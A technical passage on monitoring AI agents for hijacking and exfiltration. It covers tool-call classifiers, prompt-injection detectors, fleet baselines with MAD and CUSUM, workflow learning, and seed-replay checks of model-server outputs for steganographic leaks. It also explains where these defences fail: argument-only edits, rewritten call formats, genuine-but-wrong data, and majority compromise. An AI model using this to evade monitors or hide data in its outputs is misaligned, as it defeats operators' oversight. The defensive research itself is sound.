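Suppose one of the 768 numbers is 0.1 for the two ordinary calls and 0.7 for the email. Its mean is 0.3 and its maximum is 0.7. If the email came after 29 ordinary calls, the mean would fall to 0.12 but the maximum would still be 0.7. Using the maximum as well as the mean therefore helps preserve the signal from one bad call in a long session, although a long session is also more likely to contain a harmless call with an unusually high value.

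Finally, a classifier labels the session as harmless or attacked, and Zavrak tried several kinds. Graph neural networks such as GraphSAGE combine each call's numbers with information from the calls linked to it before pooling. The other classifiers don't use the links and work directly on the pooled embeddings, which contain 1,536 numbers. One of them, XGBoost, builds 200 decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

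The version without links also lets a gateway protect some privacy by computing the embeddings as messages arrive and deleting the text at once, but an analyst would then have nothing to read when an alarm fired.

### Content against metadata

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which the attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. About 86% of the sessions are attacks, almost the reverse of the split in ANT. The second dataset, ATBench, has 502 safe and 497 unsafe sessions. The table shows the results of four classifiers on the text of the calls, averaged over three runs, with the standard alarm threshold of 0.5.

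| Classifier | RAS-Eval AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | ATBench AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 0.769 | 0.107 | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.128 | 0.743 | 0.653 | 0.314 |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.191 | 0.784 | 0.613 | 0.211 |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.927 | 0.071 | 0.758 | 0.643 | 0.274 |

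Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 1,536 numbers, matched GraphSAGE on RAS-Eval, and both tree methods beat it. A defender could therefore leave out the graph on this data without losing performance.

XGBoost and the random forest have almost the same AUROC, but the random forest flagged 19% of harmless sessions and XGBoost about 7.1%. Zavrak did not tune the classifiers, so a higher threshold might give a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks. However, each test had only about 120 harmless sessions, which would make it hard to measure a false positive rate as low as a security team would want.

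The gap between metadata and content is large, but its exact size is unclear because Zavrak reports the metadata score of 0.640 for GraphSAGE in one table and for a related network, GAT, in another. GAT scored 0.891 on content, so content adds 25 or 28 percentage points, depending on which table is right.

Zavrak's metadata includes the tool's name, which encryption hides from a network sensor, and leaves out packet sizes, timing and destinations. The score of 0.640 therefore does not measure what such a sensor could achieve. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly changed the text inside calls, not the choice of tools, which favors a content detector. An attack that made the agent call an unfamiliar tool would be easier to detect from metadata.

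The ATBench scores are much weaker. Zavrak attributes this to short sessions, typically of two or three tool calls, and to subtler attacks. The way the dataset was made may also lower the scores. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the sessions in *ATBench*, including the tools' responses, and then had people check the labels. They often built a safe and an unsafe version of the same scenario, so a classifier cannot succeed just by recognising the topic. Some of the unsafe sessions come from the agent's own mistakes, with no attacker involved.

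ATBench was difficult for large language models too. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the models tested. It caught 87% of the unsafe sessions, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better.

Zavrak also reports an AUROC of 0.986 for XGBoost on a mixture of both datasets and 832 harmless sessions from a third source. Zavrak acknowledges that a classifier could succeed partly by recognising the third source, because its sessions came from different agent software and contained no attacks.

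### When training and test share tasks

For the RAS-Eval results above, Zavrak split the data by task, with 70% of the 80 tasks for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The classifier was therefore tested on 16 tasks that were not in its training set. To measure the effect of splitting by task, Zavrak repeated the test with GAT on a random split of the sessions, which let the same tasks appear in both the training and test sets.

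| What the classifier used | Shared tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Sharing tasks raised the AUROC by 25.8 percentage points for metadata and 10.1 for content, because the classifier had learned to recognise the tasks. If nearly all the sessions about alarms were attacked and most sessions about web searches were harmless, a classifier could score well by checking whether the agent used the alarm tool, without learning anything about attacks. The numerical code for the arguments could also help it recognise tasks, because identical arguments always produce the same code.

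A random split would have made metadata look nearly good enough to use. The metadata result on new tasks also varied a lot between the three runs (standard deviation 0.106), so metadata may be little better than guessing on some sets of tasks. The drop for content looks smaller but is still serious. The content classifier ranked a harmless session above an attacked one in 0.8% of pairs on shared tasks and 10.9% on new tasks.

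ANT's random split within tasks has the same weakness, and so does MCP-Guard's split. For MCP-Guard, Xing and colleagues put every subtype of attack in both the training and test sets, and their neural network reached 96% accuracy. All of their harmless examples were tool descriptions, while many of the attacks were commands or prompts, so the network could have learned to tell these kinds of text apart instead of recognizing attacks.

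Even Zavrak's stricter split had the same three kinds of manipulation in training and test, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle a new kind of attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out whole families of attacks from training. They recorded 4,047 sessions and gave detectors evidence from the application layer (the tool list, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript), from the operating system, or from both. On the held-out families, XGBoost scored at most 0.750 with application-layer evidence and 0.850 with both kinds. Their XGBoost used counts and other structural features instead of embeddings, so these scores are not directly comparable with Zavrak's.

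### Attacks that slip through

Recall depended strongly on what the attacker had changed. In one run of GraphSAGE on new tasks, the results were:

| What the attacker changed | Attacked sessions | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 458 | 0.869 |
| Responses only | 77 | 63 | 0.818 |
| Arguments only | 57 | 21 | 0.368 |

Overall recall was 0.82 because most of the attacks changed both. If the three kinds of attack had been equally common, recall would have been about 0.69. XGBoost might do better on the difficult cases, but Zavrak gives this breakdown only for GraphSAGE.

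Much of the weakness comes from sentence embeddings. If an attacker replaces one file path or document number with another, the embedding barely changes because the text still means almost the same thing. In the purchasing session, a lookup of the wrong supplier's contract would look normal because the tool call doesn't show which supplier the user asked about. A gateway that also reads model calls could compare the supplier in the tool call with the user's request, but agents often have good reason to use names and numbers that the user never mentioned.

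A monitor that checks responses can miss attacks in a similar way. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) simulated tool servers that behaved normally at first and later attacked the agent. Its monitor, SHIELD, learned what each server's early responses looked like and blocked later ones that differed. This cut the share of successful attacks from 69.5% to 42.7%, with an average false positive rate of 7.7%. But when a server returned real data about the wrong company or repository, the attack still succeeded 74.0% of the time with SHIELD, down from 90.6% without it. The data was genuine and in the right format, so SHIELD often had nothing unusual to detect.

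Other attacks never appear in the tool call. In one of King and colleagues' scenarios, a tool secretly read credentials and wrote them to a log. Detectors using application-layer evidence had an average AUROC of 0.586, compared with 0.976 for those using operating-system records. Application-layer evidence worked better when a planted reference in retrieved documents misled the agent, because that attack changed only text. The AUROC was then 0.906 for the application layer and 0.703 for the operating system. A gateway therefore needs to be paired with sensors on the machines that run the tools, or with a detector such as ShieldNet, which examines the traffic the tools create.

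### From research data to a working gateway

All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector could partly be recognising how glm-4-flash writes its tool-call arguments. Zavrak tested whether metadata could pick out glm-4-flash among the harmless sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, no better than guessing. That rules out a fingerprint in the metadata but not in the text. Repeating the test on the embeddings of harmless sessions would be useful, though few of those sessions came from glm-4-flash.

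Both datasets come from research benchmarks, so a company would need labelled sessions from its own agents. GAT's AUROC on RAS-Eval fell from 0.944 to 0.800 when it was trained with only a tenth of the labels, and training it first on unlabelled harmless sessions did not help. Few companies have hundreds of recorded attacks on their own agents, which is one reason systems such as TraceAegis learn templates of normal workflows instead.

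Zavrak's detector also cannot block anything, because it needs the complete session. In the purchasing example, the alarm would come after the contract had left. The detector is better suited to audits and investigations. To stop an attack, a gateway has to check each message before passing it on.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen published detectors that can do this. They look for planted instructions in a tool's response before it reaches the agent. To get responses that were certain to be harmless, Liu took tasks from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and replayed the correct tool calls without any model. Liu then inserted attacks and ran the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions planted in them. Four of the detectors show how little the rankings agreed:

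| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo responses flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

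The last three columns use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless responses in the same benchmark. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. One false alarm can stop a whole task, so PIGuard would have interrupted about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score on that benchmark. But Liu found that training on the wording of an attack was not enough to detect it reliably inside a tool response. PIGuard had trained on short prompts containing 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in τ-bench. It caught those instructions 52.1% of the time inside tool responses, compared with 55.8% for the ones it had not seen. Horizon-Labs had trained on inputs that looked like agent traffic and did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap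 between its training data and either benchmark.

The format of a call can matter just as much. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guards, which are models that approve or block one tool call before it runs. It rewrote calls as shell commands, the form in which many coding agents act, without changing what they did. On AgentDojo, this raised the false positive rates of four of the five specialised guards by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard's rose from 7.8% to 29%. The rates for the fifth, StepGuard, and for strong general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed.

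A forty-line parser that converted the commands back into standard tool calls fixed the problem for these examples, but it could not handle arbitrary code written by an agent. Some gateways change the format in a similar way. Bifrost, one of the seven that Zheng and colleagues tested, presents tools as files and lets the agent call them by writing code. A detector trained on standard calls would probably work better if placed between such a gateway and the tool servers than between the agent and the gateway.

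## Comparing agents with their own past and with their peers

Building a baseline requires past traffic but no labelled attacks. A company that runs a single agent can compare that agent only with its own past. If the company runs eleven purchasing agents on the same model, with the same tools and permissions, it can also compare each one with the other ten at the same moment.

In a fleet of eleven similar agents, the other ten act as a control group for any one of them. All eleven get busier at the end of a quarter, so an agent that has doubled its traffic along with the rest is probably fine. Peer comparison also works from a new agent's first hour, before it has a past to compare against. Some problems are visible only when several agents are monitored together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes customer-service agents that passed one problem back and forth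 until they had handled it five times, while monitoring of each agent reported normal operation.

A defender has to decide what to measure and which agents to treat as peers. Flow records give destinations, bytes and connections per hour. A gateway can add measures of tool use, and *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three: how often the agent calls each tool, the order of the calls, and the values it passes to them. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2022) compares grouping a large company's staff by personnel records with grouping them by login patterns. Grouping agents by job is usually easy, because the operator set them up for that job. It is also safer than grouping by behaviour, since a hijacked agent could be grouped with agents that normally behave the way it now does.

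*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that current frameworks for deploying agents do not maintain baselines of agent behavior across sessions, but some identity services do. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection learns each agent's normal activity and flags access to unfamiliar resources, failed attempts to reach forbidden ones, or a jump in sign-ins. Microsoft's documentation gives no detection rates.

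### Four possible results

Each comparison can show a difference or none, which gives four combinations.

| Against its own past | Against its peers | Likely harmless cause | Compromise that would look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Similar | Normal work | A hidden backdoor that nobody has triggered, or misuse too small to measure |
| Changed | Different | A new task or setting for this agent | A hijacking of this agent |
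| Changed | Similar | A busy period, or an update to the shared model or prompt | A hijacking of something the agents share, such as the model server |
| Unchanged | Different | An unusual job, or the wrong peer group | A compromise older than the baseline |

An agent that has changed while its peers have not is the clearest case, and usually the first to investigate. An agent that has always differed from its peers may need only one check, but a defender who compares agents only with their own past would have no reason to check it.

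Methods designed for people can go wrong in the case shown in the third row. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to look for insider attacks. It checks whether an employee's access to a document or database fits that person's role and contacts, with a false positive rate below 0.01%. To keep the rate that low, it discards a suspicious event if enough similar colleagues did much the same thing at about the same time, on the grounds that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one.

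That assumption is reasonable for people but not for agents that share a model server, because whoever takes over the server can change all of them at once. The filter would then discard the alarms because there were so many. A defender who copies the idea should replace the discarded alarms with a single alarm for the whole fleet.

### Scoring an agent against its peers

Suppose the eleven purchasing agents contact this many destinations in an hour:

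8, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 30

The median is 12. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 18, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 2. The robust score of the busiest agent is

$\frac{30 - 12}{1.4826 \times 2} \approx 6.1$

The factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, so the agent is about six standard deviations above its peers.

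The ordinary score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, is much less useful here. With a mean of 13.5 and a standard deviation of 5.8, the same agent scores 2.8. A threshold of 3, a common starting point, would miss it because the agent's own value inflates the standard deviation. With eleven agents, the ordinary score can never exceed 3.02, however many destinations one of them contacts.

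The robust score fails in a different situation, when many agents are compromised. The next table shows what happens as an attacker adds 18 destinations an hour to a growing number of the same eleven agents.

| Compromised agents | Median | MAD | Score of a compromised agent contacting 30 | Score of a healthy agent contacting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
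| 4 | 14 | 4 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 28 | 4 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0.0 | −6.1 |

Once more than half the agents are compromised, the median belongs to a compromised agent and the healthy ones look like outliers. In the last row, the only outlier is the one healthy agent, so an analyst who investigated only outliers would miss every compromised agent. The compromised agents' peer score had already dropped below 3 when four of the eleven were compromised, because the MAD had doubled. An attack that spreads from agent to agent could take a fleet through every row of the table, so the peer score is most useful early in an attack.

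The remedy is to also compare the fleet with its own past. If the median was 12 last week and is 30 today, the whole fleet has changed, whatever the individual scores are.

### Telling an update from a mass compromise

An update also changes the whole fleet. Suppose the operator rewrites the purchasing agents' standing instructions so that they check several more suppliers before answering. The next morning, every agent contacts about 18 more destinations an hour. An agent that went from 12 to 30 scores 6.1 against its old baseline and about zero against its peers. The scores would be the same if a hijacked model server made every agent contact 18 extra addresses an hour.

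A record of updates helps explain changes in an agent's traffic if the operator controls those updates. Another company hosting the model may change it without the operator knowing the date. An update can also be the attack, if someone tampered with the software before the operator installed it. When traffic changes at the same time as an update, a harmless explanation is therefore more likely but not proven.

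The destinations themselves are better evidence than their number. Agents that check more suppliers should contact different sites for different purchases. If all eleven start connecting to the same unfamiliar address, or if the new connections continue when the agents have no tasks, the new instructions probably don't explain the change.

Updating part of the fleet first is probably the most useful measure. The operator could give the new instructions to three agents a day before the other eight. If only the three change, the update is the likely cause, and the defender also learns what normal behavior looks like after it. If all eleven change, something else is responsible. This requires the operator to pin (fix) the model and prompt versions that each agent uses. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that monitors employees' agents. The team pins the versions and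 prompts of the system's own language models, and reruns two sets of test attacks before changing either.

An update that adds tools can also make a trained detector raise more false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests several detectors trained on records of tool calls by hiding the tools' names, as if every tool were new. The false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for a logistic regression and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of calls. Randomly replacing some tool names with "unknown" during training kept the network's false positive rate between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking attacked sessions above harmless ones. A fleet-wide burst of alarms just after a new tool is added may therefore be the detector's reaction to the tool and not a sign of an attack.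 The defender has to build a new baseline after any real change in the agents' work, and until then the old one is of little use.

### Adding up small changes

An attacker might take data so slowly that no single hour looks unusual. The cumulative-sum rule, often shortened to CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they amount to something:

$S(t) = \max(0,\ S(t-1) + x(t) - k)$

Here $x(t)$ is the agent's score at time $t$, measured against its own past, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum grows when the score is above $k$ and shrinks when it is below. It never drops below zero, so low scores during a quiet week can't offset high scores during a later attack. The defender raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold $h$.

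In this run, $k = 0.5$, $h = 4$, and the agent's baseline has a median of 12 destinations an hour and a MAD of 2. From the fifth hour, the agent contacts about three or four extra destinations.

| Hour | Destinations | Score x | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 17 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
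| 8 | 15 | 1.01 | 2.38 |
| 9 | 16 | 1.35 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.35 | 4.08 |

The alarm comes in the tenth hour, six hours into the change. No hourly score went above 1.7, so a threshold of 3 on single hours would have missed the change. An agent that suddenly contacted 30 destinations would push the sum to 5.6 in one hour, so the rule also catches large changes quickly.

A common choice for the allowance $k$ is half the smallest shift worth detecting. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) instead simulated a model that keeps adjusting itself and set $k$ to the 95th percentile of the changes that honest adjustment produced. The rule raised no false alarms in 150 honest runs of 5,000 steps each. It detected hidden drift of 0.02 per step after 7 steps, 0.05 per step after 1 step, and 0.10 per step after 0 steps. Real agents' traffic has daily rhythms and sudden changes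 of task that the simulation lacks, so false alarms would be more common.

Results on real agents also suggest that waiting for more evidence helps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) studied ordinary malfunctions in live agents, not attacks. With the same allowance for false alarms, its detector caught 57% of failures in one comparison and 38% in another, where the median number of steps left to observe was 4 instead of 8. When the comparison covered equal numbers of steps, the rates were 56% and 53%.

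The sum works only if the baseline stays fixed long enough. If the defender recalculated the median every few hours, 16 destinations would soon count as normal and the sum would fall back to zero. Changes shared by the whole fleet, such as a busy month, would also slowly push every agent over the threshold. Subtracting the fleet's median score from the agent's own score each hour removes most of that effect, but it also hides a slow compromise of the whole fleet. Catching that would require a second sum for the fleet's median.

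### Learning a normal workflow

Counts ignore the order of an agent's work. The hijacked purchasing session, in which the agent emails a contract to an outside address, contains only one extra call. The detector in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns which tools normally follow one another from a gateway's log of tool names, arguments, responses and call order.

One of their test agents helps patients find the right hospital department. It first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may be sent to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. TraceAegis learns this in three steps:

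1. It gives each tool a level, based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in past sessions, and adjusts the levels until they fit every session. Orthopaedics and psychiatry appear in either order, so they share a level.
2. It splits each session into short units that go down the levels. The patient's session becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

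TraceAegis then checks a new session in two stages. It first flags the session if it contains a unit that never appeared before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions fit, so TraceAegis would also flag a session in which the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The purchasing agent's email would fail at the first stage, unless sending contracts to outside addresses was already part of the agent's work.

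The test used the hospital agent and an agent that files purchase requests. Each had 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal sessions contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls, while the rest followed a familiar sequence with something wrong in the content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the results were:

| | Hospital agent | Purchase-request agent |
|---|---|---|
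| Precision | 0.967 | 0.930 |
| Recall | 0.963 | 0.933 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| F1 of DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| Unfamiliar sequences caught, of 150 | 141 | 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content caught, of 150 | 148 | 130 |

The result in the last row depended heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 purchase requests with wrong content. Splitting the sessions into units also helped. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

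The published scores are consistent with a test set of 300 harmless sessions per agent, of which TraceAegis flagged about 10 (3%) for the hospital agent and 21 (7%) for the other. At those rates, a fleet that runs 10,000 sessions a day would produce hundreds of false alarms daily. Abbasi and colleagues, who audited the evaluations of eleven detectors, note that about half of the TraceAegis test sessions were abnormal, and that TraceAegis was not tested on a second benchmark or on agents whose work had changed.

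The trial at a technology company was closer to real use. The company's own testers attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the result by running it, and writes a report. In a sandbox, the testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a code repository. In one variant, the agent wrote its report before running the check. In another, it ran a script that opened an outside connection instead of fetching code from a normal web address. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences the testers created (94.3%). The paper labels this recall figure as accuracy and gives no false positive rate for the trial.

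All three agents follow a nearly fixed routine, which suits the method. A coding agent that chooses its next step based on what it has just read would keep producing new units, many of them harmless. New sessions can add permitted sequences but cannot remove any, so if an attacked session gets into the learning data, its sequence counts as normal until somebody starts again from clean logs.

### The record of anomaly detection

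Security teams have tried baselines on servers and people, with mixed results. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that escape human control. A security engineer described years of attempts to automatically flag unusual server or browser behaviour and said "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures written by people for known threats had worked better. Another expert, an AI safety researcher, still thought anomaly detection was the best approach to unseen threats. The two views are compatible, since signatures cannot describe unknown attacks, and a company can use both methods.

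One reason for the poor record is that standard methods can flag harmless periodic traffic, such as scheduled backups. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a small prototype, tested on artificial traffic summaries, whose baseline made this mistake. The baseline used a score like the ordinary one above and Isolation Forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest. Its AUROC was 0.87 and its F1 was 0.74. A language model given the same numbers reached 0.93 and 0.81, but it was also told that periodic backups are harmless, so the comparison mostly shows the value of knowing the schedule. Comparing each hour with the same hour on previous days would give a simple baseline some of that knowledge. Hawryluk and colleagues' model of login counts does this by including seasonal patterns.

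As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure how many compromises are caught across a real fleet of agents by comparing each agent with its own past or with its peers. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combines a moving average of each user's activity with a comparison against people in the same role, but its users and attacks are simulated.

The closest thing to a study of a real fleet comes from Uber. After more than ten months, its system covered over 7,200 machines and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. On a benchmark of 302 tasks based on the company's own logs, 42 of them malicious, it caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, but its rates in daily use could be quite different. The system reads prompts, reasoning and tool calls on employees' machines and doesn't compare agents with their peers or their own past. In use, it found hundreds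 of credentials that people had accidentally shared outside the company's network, which is a different problem from hijacked agents. Nobody knows how many attacks it missed in use, because finding them would take a second, independent check of the same sessions.

Uber's logs would suit the missing study. The company could replay several months of them, simulate hijackings of a few agents at known times, and count how many hijackings each comparison detected and how many false alarms it raised after each software update.

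## Checking a model server's outputs for hidden leaks

An attacker who controls a model server could hide stolen data in its answers by choosing words that one of its callers can decode. Cryptographers call this steganography. The hidden data could be a login key, other customers' prompts or parts of the model itself. A baseline of the server's connections could reveal cryptocurrency mining, which requires contacting a mining pool, but leaking data through answers requires no new connection. The answers would have normal sizes and go to normal addresses, so a network sensor would have nothing to flag, and a gateway would record text that reads well.

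One defence is to cap how much data leaves the data centre. If only 10 GB goes out, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. But a cap is hard to apply to answers because customers need them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing text to make stricter caps practical, and limiting the most capable models to very short answers sent to a weaker model, which writes the full text.

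In the other defence, the operator runs a clean copy of the model on a second, trusted server. Given the same prompt and random numbers, the copy should choose nearly the same words as an uncompromised server.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a sampling step picks one, usually with some randomness. A starting value, called the seed, determines all the random numbers. An operator who logs the prompt, answer, seed and settings can therefore repeat each choice on a trusted server, called the verifier.

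The verifier reads the prompt and the logged answer in one pass and works out, at each position, which token the seed prescribes given the text so far. It doesn't generate its own answer, because one different token could change everything after it and make the comparison useless. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading a finished text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the processor can handle many tokens at once.

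Many servers, including those running the popular program vLLM, pick tokens with the Gumbel-Max method. For each token $i$, the server computes

$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$

and sends the token with the largest $z$. Here $\ell_i$ is the logit, $T$ is the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and $g_i$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With this distribution, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The same seed always produces the same $g_i$, so the verifier can recompute them.

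Suppose the purchasing agent's answer has reached "The supplier has", the temperature is 1 and three tokens are possible:

| Token | Probability | Random number | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total | Server's logit | Server's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raised | 56% | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| changed | 34% | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| kept | 9% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

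The verifier picks "changed", but the honest server sent "raised" because a tiny numerical difference made one of its logits 0.02 higher. The verifier's totals for these two tokens were only 0.01 apart, so almost any numerical difference could have reversed their order. With another seed, "raised" might have drawn 1.50 and "changed" −0.20, giving totals of 3.50 and 1.30. If the server had then sent "changed", numerical noise would be a poor explanation. Karvonen and colleagues score each token by the gap between the verifier's highest total and its total for the token sent. The gap is zero for a match, 0.01 in the first case and 2.20 in the second.

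The comparison is reliable only if the attacker can't alter the log or predict which answers the verifier will replay. The seeds must also come from a system the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who chose them could hide data without causing any mismatch. A replay checks only the text, so it would miss data hidden in the timing of packets. The operator could limit that leak by sending replies at a steady pace.

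An organisation that rents a closed model cannot do any of this, because it has no copy of the model to replay the outputs on. For an openly available model hosted by another company, Karvonen and colleagues suggest sending test prompts at temperature zero, which turns off the randomness, and replaying the answers on a trusted machine.

### Why honest servers still mismatch

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

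The order of the additions changes with the server's load, not at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) and gets identical bits every time. But servers process requests in batches, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun* how the batch affects the sums. If a request is alone, the GPU may split its sum across two processing units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, each unit already has enough work, so the GPU adds a, b, c and d in order. A customer's logits can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Different GPU models and serving programs add more variation.

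These differences can grow, because one changed token alters everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Replay avoids this problem by recomputing each token from the preceding text the server actually sent, then comparing it with the server's token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

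An operator could try to remove the noise, so that every mismatch would be suspicious. Zhao and colleagues report that existing methods, which force the same order of additions for every batch size, can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative, which pads batches to a fixed size, was 15% to 324% faster than those methods.

The deterministic modes in current serving programs are also incomplete. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang by changing the batch, how the server split a prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups gave identical logits in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some different logits in every category of test. The paper's own formally verified program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the standard modes. A changed logit does not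 always change the chosen token, so answers would differ less often than the logits did.

The verifier could also reproduce the noise. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), researchers predicted exact outputs on four types of NVIDIA GPU without special software for the calculations. Most factors that affect rounding are fixed before a server starts, with batch size the main exception. Exact replay would leave almost no room for hidden data, and a mismatch could also show that a server was running hardware or software its operator didn't expect.

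Cryptographic proofs make it possible to check an output without replaying the whole calculation, but they are far too slow for ordinary traffic. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes one recorded run with a 70-billion-parameter model that took about 13.9 hours per inference, although checking the finished proof took 46 seconds. For now, most operators have to tolerate some mismatches and set a limit on how many they will accept.

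### Detecting an altered model

Replay can reveal a server that runs the wrong model or altered software even if it hides nothing in its answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated this by changing one setting at a time. They averaged the gap scores over many tokens, because a slightly altered model still matched the reference on more than 95% of tokens. When the model's weights were stored at much lower precision, in 4 bits per number, they could detect the change with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

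The results were weaker when the honest servers used different hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap score could no longer separate the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, from ordinary variation. With the same hardware and software on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough. A defender therefore gains a lot from a verifier that matches the production servers' hardware and software, at least until exact replay becomes routine.

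The same team also compared compressed copies of the model's internal calculations, which detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. This method doesn't help against hidden messages, because the copies show only that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words. An attacker could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit valid copies.

### A limit on what each token can carry

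In 2025, several of the DiFR researchers worked with others to turn replay into a limit on theft through a server's answers. They estimated how likely it is that ordinary noise would have led an honest server to send a particular token, given the seed. The simplified form of the score used by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, is

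$\text{score} = \ln \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the prescribed token's total and the sent token's, $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A matching token has a gap of zero and scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. With $\sigma = 1$ and a threshold of −5, a token fails once the gap exceeds about 3.5.

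The rule sorts tokens into three tiers. It also uses the rank of the token's raw logit, before any random numbers.

| Tier | Condition | Most hidden data one token can carry |
|---|---|---|
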